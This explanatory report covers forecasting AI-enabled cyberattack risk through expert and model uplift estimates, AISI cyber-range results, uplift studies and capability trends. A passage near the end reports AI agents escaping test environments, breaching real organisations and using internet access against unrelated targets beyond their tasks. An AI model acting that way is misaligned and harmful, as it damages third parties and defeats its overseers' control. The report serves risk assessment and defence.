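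The experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, their disagreement about the quantities grew, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may arise because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If so, the closer agreement on probabilities doesn't mean that the experts understood the steps better than they understood the criminals' business.

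The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, since someone who knows that eight equally informed colleagues disagree has a reason to be less certain. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. The correlations varied from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.8 (a strong one), with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore seem to be systematically too sure or too unsure of themselves. These correlations don't show who was right, because a confident outlier may know something the others don't.

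A few answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was only a third of the baseline, probably because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same value for all five capability levels of one risk factor. This could be a sign of fatigue, but it could also be sincere, since an expert who thinks that skill at cryptography puzzles is unrelated to the size of a ransom should give the same answer at every level.

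Estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty for risk factors linked to BountyBench than for those linked to Cybench. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant, or that the five tasks chosen from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. Another possible explanation is that the steps linked to BountyBench have baselines of 50% to 70%, while encryption, linked to Cybench, starts at 80% and has little room to rise.

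A larger panel would help with some of these problems. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With so many participants, one careless answer hardly affects the median. But they still had to infer the risk of an epidemic from a test, and asking more people wouldn't correct any mistake that most of them made in doing so.

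### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI's nine risk models need thousands of estimates, far more than it could ask of human experts, so it tested whether a language model could replace them. The nine experts worked only on the ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the estimates of uplift, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

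Murray, Quarks and colleagues gave the model five personas, descriptions of imaginary experts with different backgrounds, hoping to get more varied answers. One describes the leader of a "red team", a group that companies hire to attack them as a test. This expert has worked for large companies, cares about staying undetected, and pays attention to what works in practice.

For each question, the model receives the baseline and a description of the benchmark task. It breaks the task into steps, considers what else an AI that can solve the task could do, and makes a first estimate. Before giving a final estimate, it must check whether it is too confident and consider what the first estimate would imply in practice. The researchers also tried letting the personas revise their estimates in a second round, but the results were no better.

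In the ransomware example, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

Even the small differences can matter once an analyst multiplies the estimates for several steps. If the estimates for five steps were each 6% too low, the estimated overall chance of success would be 27% too low. The larger differences matter much more. If the estimates for both the number of attackers and the number of attempts were 70% too low, the estimated number of attacks would be less than a tenth of the true number. Partly for this reason, the human experts' estimates gave a much larger increase in total risk than the model's did.

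The human experts may not have been right about the quantities, since they disagreed widely and a few very high answers could have pulled up their average. The model's answers varied less, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues think could reflect either genuine agreement or personas that were too similar. The second explanation seems likely, since all five personas are the same model with different instructions. Any mistake it learned in training will probably appear in all five answers.

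The model's uncertainty estimates were also less consistent than those of human experts. The experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody had seen such systems yet. The model's uncertainty varied little across capability levels and was lowest for the AI systems available in 2025.

For some risk factors, the model gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although it was told that the AI could solve both. It may have based its estimates on each task's relevance to the step, as two members of group A appear to have done with Unbreakable. Murray, Quarks and colleagues also suggest that the model's estimates may reflect the tasks' difficulty better than their own ranking does. The nine human experts' estimates rose more steadily with difficulty, but seeing all the tasks at once may have encouraged the experts to give a higher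 number for each harder task.

### Agreement and accuracy

In SaferAI's earlier tests, reported by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, its language-model estimators could partly predict first solve times from task descriptions. They generally estimated higher uplift for harder tasks, and their answers changed sensibly when the researchers described a stronger attacker or a better defence. In another test, uplift estimates based on Cybench results were always within 3.6 percentage points of estimates for the same AI systems based on BountyBench results.

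An estimator that failed these tests would be useless, but one that always gave half the true uplift could pass them all. An estimator that rarely gave a large uplift would also easily produce the small difference between the two benchmarks.

The estimators' numbers and reasons also matched those of group B, the more cautious of the pilot's two groups, which had two people for the hardest tasks. If group A was right about how much criminals lack technical skill, the estimators share group B's error. The experts within each group agreed closely, but the two groups were 34 points apart on Frog WAF, so at least one group must have been far from the truth. Murray, Barrett and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Language models and human experts are especially likely to share errors because the models learned from many of the same public reports that the experts read.

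Lorenz and Fritz later tested language models on questions with known answers. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's study of the nine cyberattack models.) They took published results for AI systems on three hacking benchmarks: BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, which contains 1,507 real software flaws. They hid one result at a time and asked five personas to estimate it from the rest.

The two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models' ranges were less reliable and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

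This is good evidence that language models can estimate how well an AI system will do on a benchmark. It is weaker evidence that they can estimate uplift, for three reasons.

- **The answers are benchmark scores.** Nobody had to infer what a score means for a real attack, which is where the experts in the pilot disagreed.
- **The models depended on names.** When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the estimates for Cybench and CyberGym no longer followed the true scores at all. Most of the improvement came from revealing the systems' names. An analyst who wants to know about a future system can't give its name, only a capability level.
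- **Better systems were harder to judge.** On CyberGym, the estimates were furthest off when the hidden system had done better than all the others. A forecast about a future AI system is usually a case of this kind.

Lorenz and Fritz also put the questions from SaferAI's two human studies to panels of language models, in two rounds as in the originals. The models' training data ended before SaferAI published either study, so they couldn't have copied the answers. The models agreed with the human experts on most questions. Across these studies and a third one, on rising sea levels, the models and experts differed most on forecasts far into the future and on open-ended counts, where the experts were also least certain.

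In the ransomware study, one difference had another cause. The language models' written reasoning showed that one question was unclear about what to assume. Such ambiguity can change an answer a great deal. For example, at SaferAI's baseline, the group has an 80% chance of encrypting the files if it has already spread through the network, but a 52% chance if it still has to do so. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and asked the models again, the estimates became consistent.

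Part of the apparent disagreement between human experts and language models may therefore have come from the wording. But only the language models answered the clearer question, and the researchers already knew what the experts had said. Testing whether the wording was the cause would require asking human experts the clearer question too.

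## Checking the estimates against simulated attacks and real incidents

The experts and language models in SaferAI's studies estimated what attackers could do with an AI model without seeing a model carry out an attack. Other researchers have since watched models attack whole simulated networks and, in a few cases, real ones. An analyst can use these observations to correct the estimates for single steps of an attack, but must keep track of which conditions of a real attack were missing.

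### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested models on capture-the-flag exercises and then began to build cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the exercises were too simple, differed too much from real networks, and left out most of the monitoring that defenders do.

The best-known AISI range is "The Last Ones", a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. To steal data from a protected internal database, the model has to complete 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers group the steps into nine milestones so that they can score runs that stop before the end (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A second range, "Cooling Tower", adds the control systems of an industrial site.

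Both ranges are easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in, and nobody defends the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* states that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model paid no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. The builders of The Last Ones also left a route to the data on purpose, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges. (CAISI is the American counterpart of the British institute.)

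In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version completed both ranges. By the summer, the best closed models, which only their developers can run, completed The Last Ones in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, completed it in one of ten.

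| Model | Range | Completed runs | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

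Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so AISI expects that the model would have scored higher with more tokens.

The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, which are wide because ten runs is a small sample. If a model completes six runs out of ten, its true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. On The Last Ones, the older version of Mythos Preview completed three of ten runs and the newer version completed six. If the two were equally capable, chance would split nine completions at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI has better evidence of improvement from another range, which the newer version completed and the older one couldn't.

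More runs would solve this problem cheaply. Estimating a rate of 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 90 runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 90 runs would cost less than $8,000. But all 90 would be on the same network. Criminals attack many companies, each with its own weaknesses, so a single run on each of 90 different networks would be more useful for a risk model.

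### How one step affects the next

An isolated exercise starts from a clean state and gives the solver everything it needs. In a range, a model has to recognise that a password it finds will be useful much later, remember it, and deal with the effects of its own earlier mistakes.

Suppose a model solves each of two exercises half the time, and each exercise represents one step of an attack. If the results are independent, the model will get through both steps in 25% of real attempts. If both results depend on whether it made a good plan at the start, it may succeed at both or fail at both, and the figure rises towards 50%. If the method that gets it through the first step usually ruins the second, the figure could be close to zero. The exercise scores are the same in all three cases, so forecasters have to test the whole sequence to find out which one applies.

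Small differences in reliability at each step compound over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to complete 30% of its runs, and at 98.4% to complete 60%. An expert who saw only the single-step scores would hardly notice the improvement, although the model would complete twice as many attacks.

But the steps probably aren't equally hard. In April, Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps. Three completed all 32, so the other seven stopped at about step 18 on average. If the steps were equally hard and independent, those seven would have stopped at about step 12. Seven runs are too few to prove much, but this fits TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, which describes the later steps as requiring longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. If the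 later steps are harder, a model that averages 22 of 32 steps has done less than two-thirds of the work.

AISI also points out that a run can stall either because the model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't plan and work steadily for so long. The ransomware group's members can do the planning themselves, so a model that stalls for the second reason could help them much more than you would expect from its completion rate.

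A cyber range also leaves out the dependence between a company's own defences. In SaferAI's model, the 65% chance of spreading through the network should apply only to companies where the group has already run its program and gained administrator rights. Companies that failed to stop those steps probably have weaker security than average, which makes the next step easier. To measure that effect, testers would need many networks with different levels of security.

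### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The model has to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

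Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut off a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With so few runs, the new models' true success rates could be as low as about 75%, but the gap between them and the old model is far too large to be chance.

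Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made the attack easier than it would be in reality:

- Automated security software protected the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts.
- AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked the latest security updates.
- A wrong network setting let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without breaking into the outer ones first. They still had no passwords.
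- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.

The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. Some of these differences could make a real company harder to attack and others easier. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed the range's security design, noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. The NCSC thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies without human help. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

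A test by the US cybersecurity agency CISA shows how much a security team can matter. CISA had its own testers attack two organisations that run critical infrastructure. At one, the security team stopped the first intrusion within minutes. At the other, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, the team received alerts but largely let the attack continue. The testers eventually gained full control of both networks, but at the first organisation only after they continued from a position inside the network. Two organisations are too few to estimate a success rate, but the difference between them makes it hard to justify applying a single correction for "active defenders" to every company.

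GPT-6 Astra also did less well against other targets. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware without planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at every level except the hardest, where neither solved anything. It still failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges. An analyst could call the model nearly unbeatable or notice mainly its limits, depending on whether they saw only Zero Energy or only Irregular's results.

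AISI has also let models probe its cloud environment. One found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI has since fixed the flaw. But when models searched the source code for problems, experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise, which took more human time than any other method. A criminal group without such engineers might get much less out of the same model.

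### Revising the ransomware estimate

Zero Energy tests roughly three steps of the ransomware attack on a small company: gaining administrator rights, finding the way around the network and spreading through it. In SaferAI's baseline, a group completes all three in 39% of cases (0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65). If an analyst took the range result at face value and replaced this figure with 75% to 100%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds would rise from 6.4% to between 12% and 17%.

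The result can't justify a larger increase than that, because it doesn't cover the other steps. The models didn't have to find a way in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy out files, encrypt them or negotiate a ransom. Even for the three steps the result does cover, 100% is too high, because a model can't reach a disconnected backup by hacking, however skilled it is.

The range's lack of a security team matters less for an attack on a company with 100 employees than for SaferAI's espionage scenario. A company that size rarely has people watching its network at night, but a defence ministry does. The range result is therefore better evidence about the attack on the company than about the espionage.

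The time and cost of the runs may be more informative than the completion rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while SaferAI's baseline allows about five days of one person's work for an attempt. At $168 each, the group's 200 attempts a year would cost about $34,000, less than 2% of its estimated income from ransoms. If the group used the time it saved to attack three times as many companies, the expected damage would triple, a larger increase than the improvement in the three steps could produce.

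That calculation assumes the group can use such a model freely. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are available only with safeguards, and the only downloadable model in the table completed the much easier range once in ten runs. Haigh expects downloadable models to reach Astra's level during 2027.

### People with and without AI

The ranges test models working alone, and AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. SaferAI's experts, however, had to estimate how much better a group of criminals does with a model than without one. An uplift study would measure that difference, especially if the researchers chose at random who got access to AI.

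*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had none, with experts, and with the models alone. The comparison with the models alone can show whether people add anything. If a model does better by itself than with a beginner in charge, a forecast based on the beginner's results would underestimate what the model can do unsupervised. The researchers also wanted to find out when AI stops helping beginners and when it makes their work worse.

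In cybersecurity, the closest published studies are about defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) asked 34 people to recognise phishing mail and 24 others to look for signs of an intrusion. With help from a language model, participants raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which people will repair security flaws with and without AI. The researchers expect that participants will find AI helpful and work faster with it, but that their repairs will be less secure.

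None of these studies provides an uplift figure for the ransomware group. Tariq and colleagues' results could inform the defender's side of the estimate, since a company whose staff recognise more intrusions is harder to attack.

A study of attackers would have to be large. Suppose a model raises the group's chance of running its malware from 50% to 65%, as in the earlier example of an expert's answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 170 people in each condition. If each spent 20 hours on a range, the study would take about 6,800 hours of skilled work. Smaller studies could still detect very large effects, or rule them out.

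### Real incidents

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used its models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes it as the first large-scale espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. It also mentions reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in another Asian country.

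Other intrusions happened by accident while developers and evaluators were testing models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

AISI also had an incident after it gave agents internet access to make a test more realistic. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people and systems unrelated to their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests and was able to resume most of its work by October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time.

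These incidents are strong evidence that an attack of this kind can be done. They also bear on the argument of the more cautious group in SaferAI's pilot study, that real attacks involve too many connected problems, because at least some AI systems have now solved enough of those problems to get into real networks. An expert who had estimated a zero chance of an AI doing this without close human direction would have to raise that estimate.

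Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. One known success could have come from two attempts or 2,000. An AI company can look for misuse of its own models but can't see what criminals do with a model they have downloaded. If the victim doesn't know that the attacker used AI, even a successful attack won't appear in any count of AI incidents.

The number of runs is public for AISI's incident, which happened while AISI was testing seven models on two ranges, with 122 runs in total. Dividing the number of runs that went wrong by 122 would show how often agents went beyond their task when they had internet access and, as CyberScoop reports, their developers' filters against hacking were off. An analyst needs the success rate of attempted attacks, which could be much higher or lower because a criminal group chooses its victim and tries to break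 in every time.

### What criminals say about AI

An attack can be feasible and still rare if few attackers know how to carry it out or want to. Some evidence on this comes from forums where criminals trade tools and advice. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examines their interest in "dark AI" language models. Sellers advertise these models as free of safeguards and often as specially trained for crime. Forum users speculated at length about them and often asked for free access, but posted very little about whether the products helped them automate crimes, learn skills or write malware.

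The study appeared in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so it can't show how criminals responded to the models that completed AISI's ranges. *All the Pieces Matter!* (November 2026) divides online fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages, from acquiring capabilities to getting the money out. Most of the discussion of AI was about capabilities. The two stages in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money together contained only eight AI events out of more than 1,000. AI first came up in those stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

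Both studies are evidence that AI did not quickly turn large numbers of amateurs into effective criminals. They provide weaker evidence about ransomware affiliates and almost no evidence about intelligence services, which don't discuss their methods on public forums. A group that had found a profitable way to use AI would also have good reason to keep quiet about it. People may also stop mentioning a tool once it becomes ordinary. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, posts about AI attracted extra attention where AI was still rare, but where it was common they attracted no more than other posts.

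Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites a similar argument from sceptics, who observe that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, yet its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. This counts against predictions of immediate mass damage, but the models could still be helping attackers. A moderate increase in ordinary crime would be hard to see in statistics as unreliable as those on ransomware.

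In the ransomware example, ten groups make 2,000 attempts a year, and about 128 succeed. If a model doubles the success rate of any group that uses it well, the total rises to about 141 when one group does so and to 256 when all ten do. The ranges provide some evidence about the doubling, but an analyst has little more than forum posts and a handful of incidents to estimate how many groups use the model well.

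## Forecasting for models that do not yet exist

Testers cannot run a future model on a cyber range, so an analyst forecasting its harm has to estimate which capability level the best models will have reached by a given date, and how much harm attackers would do with a model at that level. These estimates are better kept separate because they need different evidence. Trends in test results help with the capability level. The harm depends on criminals, companies and prices, and someone who is good at extrapolating test results may know little about those.

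### Combining the two forecasts

Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a criminal group will get its malware to work at the end of next year. As in SaferAI's pilot study, the group succeeds 25% of the time without AI. The other numbers are invented:

| Level of the best models | Chance of this level | Chance that the step succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 20% |
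| Top | 30% | 55% | 16.5% |
| Forecast | | | 42.5% |

The analyst multiplies the two chances in each row and adds up the products, which gives 42.5%.

The forecast is weakest at the top level, which covers every model that solves the benchmark's hardest tasks, including models that could solve far harder tasks than the benchmark contains. The experts who estimated a 55% chance of success were picturing a model that can only just solve those hardest tasks. If next year's models are much more capable than that and raise the chance of success to 90%, the forecast becomes 53%. The analyst should report both forecasts, because the benchmark cannot show which is closer.

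A more precise capability forecast would hardly help in this example. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the middle level to the top one adds only 1.5 points to the harm forecast. Even certainty that models will reach the top level would raise the harm forecast only to 55%, assuming the experts' estimate for that level is right. Finding out what attackers can do with a model beyond the benchmark's ceiling would be more useful.

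For an attack with several steps, the analyst has to multiply the steps within each level before averaging over the levels. Suppose the attack has two steps like this one, and a top-level model raises both to 90%. Averaging each step first gives 53% twice, and 0.53 × 0.53 is 28%. The correct answer is 34%, because a very capable model helps with both steps at once:

0.2 × 0.30² + 0.5 × 0.40² + 0.3 × 0.90² = 0.34

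An analyst who considers only the most likely level can make a larger error. If attackers would do $150 million of damage a year with a lower-level model, $300 million with a middle one and $1.2 billion with a top one, the expected damage is $540 million. The analyst would forecast only $300 million, because the middle level is the most likely. The top level accounts for two-thirds of the expected damage, even though models have only a 30% chance of reaching it.

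### Where the chances come from

A common way to forecast capability is to extrapolate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI calculates time horizons from a set of self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Using an 80% success rate and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

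AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. The curve has a doubling time, which is how long the time horizon takes to double:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

If the best models have a time horizon of one hour today, their time horizon in 12 months will be 2.8 hours with a doubling time of eight months, 5.9 hours with 4.7 months, and 16 hours with three months. An analyst who assigns these doubling times probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and sets the boundaries between levels at four and 12 hours, gets the probabilities in the table above. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, so the top level would be beyond what the set can measure.

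Time horizons don't translate directly into SaferAI's capability levels. SaferAI requires a success rate above 90%, while the time horizons use 80%. The task times also differ, because Cybench's first solve times come from the fastest team in a competition and AISI's are for an expert working on the task. A two-hour task on one scale may be a four-hour task on the other. The analyst has to convert between them by judgement or run the same models on both sets of tasks.

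### How capability forecasts have fared

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and gave no new doubling time that included them.

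Shortening the estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7 means that, over two years, a 16-minute horizon grows to about nine hours instead of about two. Even the faster rate looks too slow. At that rate, growing from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 23 months, but Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, less than a year after Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. Six tasks can't establish a precise horizon, and other long tasks might be harder for a model, but these caveats don't easily explain such a large gap.

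AISI had tested how much its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range shows only that the past results agree with one another. It does not measure the uncertainty of a forecast, and the next two models broke the trend. AISI describes the curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

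Other researchers have estimated similar rates:

| Researchers | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR, as calculated by AISI | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive hacking | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive hacking | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

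METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used METR's method with ten security professionals. Lyptus's two figures show how much the choice of period matters. Over 12 months, the longer period implies 2.3-fold growth in time horizons, and the shorter one implies 4.3-fold growth.

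All of these doubling times describe models that newer ones have overtaken, and AISI's tasks may no longer be able to produce a better estimate. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. With the limit, AISI can still compare models, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could do. Time horizons were meant to avoid the saturation that makes ordinary benchmarks useless, but they do so only while someone keeps adding longer tasks.

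AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, was also wrong. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro.

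Because the errors all went in the same direction, forecasters could reasonably give faster progress more weight than a fitted curve does. They would have less reason to assume that each new doubling time will be shorter than the last. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI currently sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. In May, though, it had cautioned that its results don't show how the pace will change, and the December range result is no better evidence of that because it compares only a few models on one network. A developer could also run short of money or computing power before any slowdown appeared in test results.

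### What "indicative" means

To estimate the harm at each level, an analyst could use SaferAI's pilot study. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues connected the experts' answers with a curve that gives a chance of success for any first solve time. They gave less weight to answers on which the experts disagreed more. They conclude that the curve could provide "indicative probability estimates for future models", based on those models' Cybench scores.

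An indicative probability shows direction and scale, but nobody has checked it against outcomes. The pilot supports the claim that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would help criminals more than one that solves only the easiest, and that the increase in probability would be some tens of percentage points, not a fraction of a point. It isn't precise enough to distinguish 45% from 55%. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues describe the curve as an illustration of the general trend, not as a precise estimate at each point.

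They also suggest that the more cautious of their two groups may have given the minimum level of uplift. But the real uplift could be even lower if companies' security software stops nearly all malware, regardless of who wrote it.

The curve ends at 330 minutes, the first solve time of Frog WAF, while the hardest Cybench task took almost 25 hours. Any estimate for that task depends heavily on the shape used to extend the curve. A straight line fits the five average estimates well, but it passes 100% at about 14 hours, which is impossible for a probability. A curve that adds the same number of percentage points with each doubling of solve time fits less well and gives about a 60% chance of success at 25 hours. Five averages aren't enough to show which shape is right beyond 330 minutes, where no expert gave an estimate.

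The nine risk models of December 2025 have the same limits. Murray, Quarks and colleagues call them "static, forward-looking mappings" from capabilities to risk and present them as a way to forecast risk as AI improves, but they also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Both statements can be true if the forecast is about the direction of risk. Their estimates of total risk are significantly higher for a model that solves every task in both benchmarks than for the best models of 2025. Using a dollar figure from the highest level as a forecast for next year would go beyond what they claim.

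### What a fixed mapping holds constant

Murray, Quarks and colleagues think their mappings can adapt to changing risks because an analyst can enter the latest benchmark scores. But only the scores are updated, so the estimate for a given score is the same whether a model reaches it in 2026 or in 2030, although much else about attacks may have changed by 2030.

Defences may be better by the time a future model is released. After the Zero Energy result, Infosecurity Magazine reports, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, not days. If faster repairs halved the ransomware group's chance of getting in, from 60% to 30%, its overall chance of success would fall from 6.4% to 3.2%. A model would then have to double the group's combined chance of completing the other steps to make up for this. But Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice was new, and small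 companies that ignored it before may continue to do so.

Attackers may become better at using AI. The cautious group in the pilot thought this skill was rare, and its estimates are too low if the skill has since become common. According to Help Net Security, AISI pointed out that a larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could improve on the Zero Energy results.

Prices also fall. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would have the same capability level if it were based on Zero Energy, but the newer model cut the median cost of a successful run from $429 to $168 and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The ransomware group would save roughly $50,000 a year, though the time saved would be worth more to it. Lower prices matter most to attackers who have little money or want to try thousands of targets that each pay little.

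Access is harder to forecast, because it depends on what developers decide to release and how well their safeguards work. AISI found that downloadable models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. It later found a narrower gap for two newer downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each capability level, an analyst therefore needs one date for when any model reaches it and another for when criminals can use such a model without effective safeguards. If the gap is ten months, a forecast that uses the first date for both will include ten months of harm that most attackers can't yet cause. If somebody immediately steals the model or gets around its safeguards, the first date is the right one.

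A mapping also covers only the attacks that someone thought to include. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central limitation of current risk analysis. They call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", and they propose that analysts invent catastrophic scenarios and refine them before estimating anything. This would lengthen the list, but it can't show when the list is complete, and an invented scenario has no base rate to start an estimate from.

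Some evidence suggests that new models do things their testers haven't seen before. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models carried out original security research, which AISI had not observed on its earlier ranges. The models still had to gain administrator rights and move through the network, so SaferAI's list of steps would cover what they did. An analyst who considered only known techniques might have underestimated their chance of success at each step.

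In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). By December, the NCSC was advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. Both of SaferAI's studies date from 2025. Their structure makes them fairly easy to update, since an analyst can change the estimated chance of initial access without changing the other steps. But asking the experts again takes about as much work as asking them the first time.

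### Looking back at the pilot's estimates

Mythos Preview solved every AISI task of eight hours or more, so the best models can very probably solve Frog WAF, the task the pilot used to mark saturation of Cybench. Researchers should therefore be able to check whether the experts were right about such models.

Their range of 40% to 65%, up from 25% without AI, implies that groups using such a model would complete 1.6 to 2.6 times as many attacks if nothing else changed. If one group in ten used it, the total would rise by only 6% to 16%. Nobody would notice that increase if investigators record about 100 attacks of this kind a year, because chance will often move the number by ten in either direction.

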